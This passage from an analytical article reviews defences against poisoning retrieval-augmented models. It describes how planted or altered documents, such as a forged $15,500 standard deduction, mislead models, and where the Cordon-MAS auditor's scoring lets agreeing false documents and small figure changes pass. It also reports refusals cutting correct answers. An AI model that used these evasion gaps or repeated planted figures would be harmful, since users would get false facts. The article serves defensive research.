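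| True new rule in one document | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| Planted false rule in one document | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| False rule that half of the comparable claims support | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Approved |
| Minor detail in one document | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | Approved |

The formula can't distinguish the true new rule from the planted one, because it measures how isolated a claim is, not whether it is false. It also can't reject any claim with support of 0.35 or more, which helps explain why false documents that agreed with one another so often passed the audit.

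The score is poorly suited to detecting small changes in a figure. Two claims count as agreeing if they have the same entity, a similar relation, and objects that share more than half of their distinct words. "$15,000 for single filers" and "$15,500 for single filers" share three of five, so the genuine figure would count as support for the altered one. If the extractor recorded only the amounts, the objects would share no words and the claims would disagree.

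Influence has a similar problem, because changing a number barely changes an embedding. If removing the altered claim changes the answer from $15,500 to $15,000 and the two answers have a similarity of 0.98, the influence is only about 0.02. The auditor would then approve the claim even if no source supported it.

### Fewer false answers, but fewer answers

The main test used 241 questions from five datasets. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Cordon-MAS, compared with 27.5% against ordinary RAG and 14.3% against RobustRAG, the best of the other defences.

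This result is partly due to the extractor. On average, 151 false documents per dataset reached it, but it produced claims from only 42 of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a better extractor might let more attacks through.

Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions when there was no attack. About 82% of those answers were correct, so Yu and colleagues estimate that it answered 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for ordinary RAG. These estimates mix different sets of questions, because the 60% answer rate covers five datasets and the 82% accuracy covers only three. On those three, ordinary RAG was correct 60% of the time, not 53%.

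The table compares the systems on the three datasets with results for both. The third column multiplies the first two.

| Questions | Answered by Cordon-MAS | Correct when it answered | Correct overall | Ordinary RAG correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 74% | 86% | 64% | 46% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 78% | 39% | 66% |
| MS MARCO | 79% | 81% | 64% | 67% |
| Average | 68% | 82% | 56% | 60% |

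The average difference is still about four points, but it combines a large gain on scientific claims with a large loss on ordinary factual questions, which are closer to what people ask a tax service.

Between 4% and 6% of the answers that Cordon-MAS did give were plainly wrong, compared with 12% to 30% for ordinary RAG. The refusal rate depended partly on the wording of the prompts. Yu and colleagues raised the share of SciFact questions that the system answered from 14% to 74% by rewriting them. The system answered only 40% of HotpotQA questions, because they require facts from several documents and the extractor handles each document separately.

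### Must a model be influenced by what it reads?

Yu and colleagues argue that no prompt can fully protect a model, because it can't inspect text without attending to it and can't attend to it without being influenced. In a standard transformer, the attention weight of token j is

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

where s_j is the token's relevance score. The exponential is always positive, so every token the model attends to has some weight, including those in a false document.

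But a positive weight may be too small to matter. If a token's score is 20 below another's, its weight is at most about two billionths, which would rarely change a word of the answer. Yu and colleagues call their argument informal. They found that attacks still succeeded 24% of the time with the instruction and 10% with the screening step, but they didn't establish that attention caused those failures or that no better prompt could prevent them.

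Another of their experiments is hard to square with the idea that isolation provides the protection. They removed one component at a time and averaged the attack success rate over the five datasets:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete Cordon-MAS | 6% |
| Without the gate | 29% |
| Without the auditor | 41% |

Without the auditor, attacks succeeded more often than they did against ordinary RAG in the main test (27.5%), even though the synthesizer still saw only cards, not the original documents. The comparison is rough because the averages come from different runs, but it suggests that hiding the original documents from the synthesizer does little good unless something also rejects the false claims.

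Research on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, has had mixed results. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the effect inside Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that it depended on what the model knew. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the median effect was zero for real quantities and almost total for invented ones. Bose points out that using the only number available may be reasonable. A deduction set after a model's training is like an invented quantity because the model hasn't learned its value.

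Some systems are built on the assumption that the model will read false text. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) has models from several companies answer and vote, so a document has to mislead more than one of them. The paper compares its system with Cordon-MAS and notes that nobody has tested either system against the other's attacks.

### Four responses to a contradiction

After software flags a figure, it can block the passage, substitute the consensus value, refuse to answer, or show the user both values with their sources. The table compares these responses when the flagged figure is false and when it is a genuine update. In both cases, the other documents give $15,000.

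| Response | Flagged figure is a forged $15,500 | Flagged figure is a genuine new $15,750 |
|---|---|---|
| Block the passage | $15,000 if another retrieved passage gives it, otherwise no figure | $15,000, which is out of date, or no figure |
| Substitute the consensus value | $15,000, which is correct | $15,000, which is out of date |
| Refuse | No answer | No answer |
| Show both values | The user has to choose | The user has to choose, but dates would help |

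Blocking and substitution both depend on the software having correctly identified which figure is false. Substitution is riskier in one way, because it always supplies a confident answer and the user can't see that anything was replaced.

Patil tested substitution with the eight questions on which TinyLlama had repeated every altered figure. RAGShield replaced the altered passages with ones containing the reference values, and TinyLlama then gave the reference value for seven of them. The Medicare premium was the exception because of the formatting mismatch in its decimals.

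The test had only eight questions, some with outdated reference values, and the 95% interval runs from 53% to 98%. Patil acknowledges that TinyLlama is far weaker than the models public services would use. It copied whatever figure it received, so the test mainly shows that changing the passage changes the answer. A stronger model might flag an altered figure without help, or might answer with a value from its training data instead.

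Patil also reports that substitution reduced total harm from $3,032 to $120, or 96%. The eight changes in the paper's list add up to $3,860, or $4,520 with the monthly amounts converted to annual ones, so it's unclear how Patil calculated the $3,032 total.

Refusing to answer prevents the system from stating a false figure, but it lets an attacker block answers by planting contradictions. In He's tests on building regulations, refusals also removed most of the correct answers. A system can avoid some refusals by sending contradictions to a reviewer before anyone asks a question. In the PDF test from *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, this produced 173 items to review from 860 chunks of text.

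Showing both values keeps information that the other responses discard, but users may not investigate further. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew Research study in which people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered health questions less accurately when the AI summary above the search results was wrong. The answer itself should therefore state both figures, who published them and when, instead of relying on users to discover the disagreement by following a link.

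Users seem to tolerate visible disagreement fairly well. In *First Impressions* (2026), which paired AI summaries with user reviews, 89.3% of participants said they had enough information when the two agreed, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted.

### A tax figure and a disputed statistic

The best response depends on why the sources disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) propose in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that a system should give the newest value when others are outdated, ignore misinformation, and present both sides neutrally when opinions or research findings conflict.

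Researchers tested how models handle conflicting sources, using 458 questions with real search results. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode handled conflicting opinions and findings appropriately only 36% of the time. This rose to 73% when the model first classified the conflict, and to 88% when the researchers told it the type of conflict. The best model identified the type correctly only 65% of the time. The models date from 2025. Only five of the questions involved misinformation, so the results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

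The standard deduction has one correct value for a given year and type of taxpayer, so showing $15,000 and $15,500 side by side would make a forged figure look as credible as the genuine one. The system should look for the latest law or IRS decision and use that value, even if most of the other documents disagree. If it can't find one, it should decline to give an amount and direct the user to the IRS. Refusing does little harm here because the user can look up the official figure there.

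A disputed statistic may have no authoritative source. Suppose one survey estimates that 15% of eligible people fail to claim a benefit, and another estimates 25%. Both surveys may be honest but use different definitions or samples, so substituting the more commonly reported figure would hide a real disagreement. The system should show both figures, with their dates and methods. It still has to check where each figure came from, or an attacker could publish an invented third estimate and have it listed beside them.
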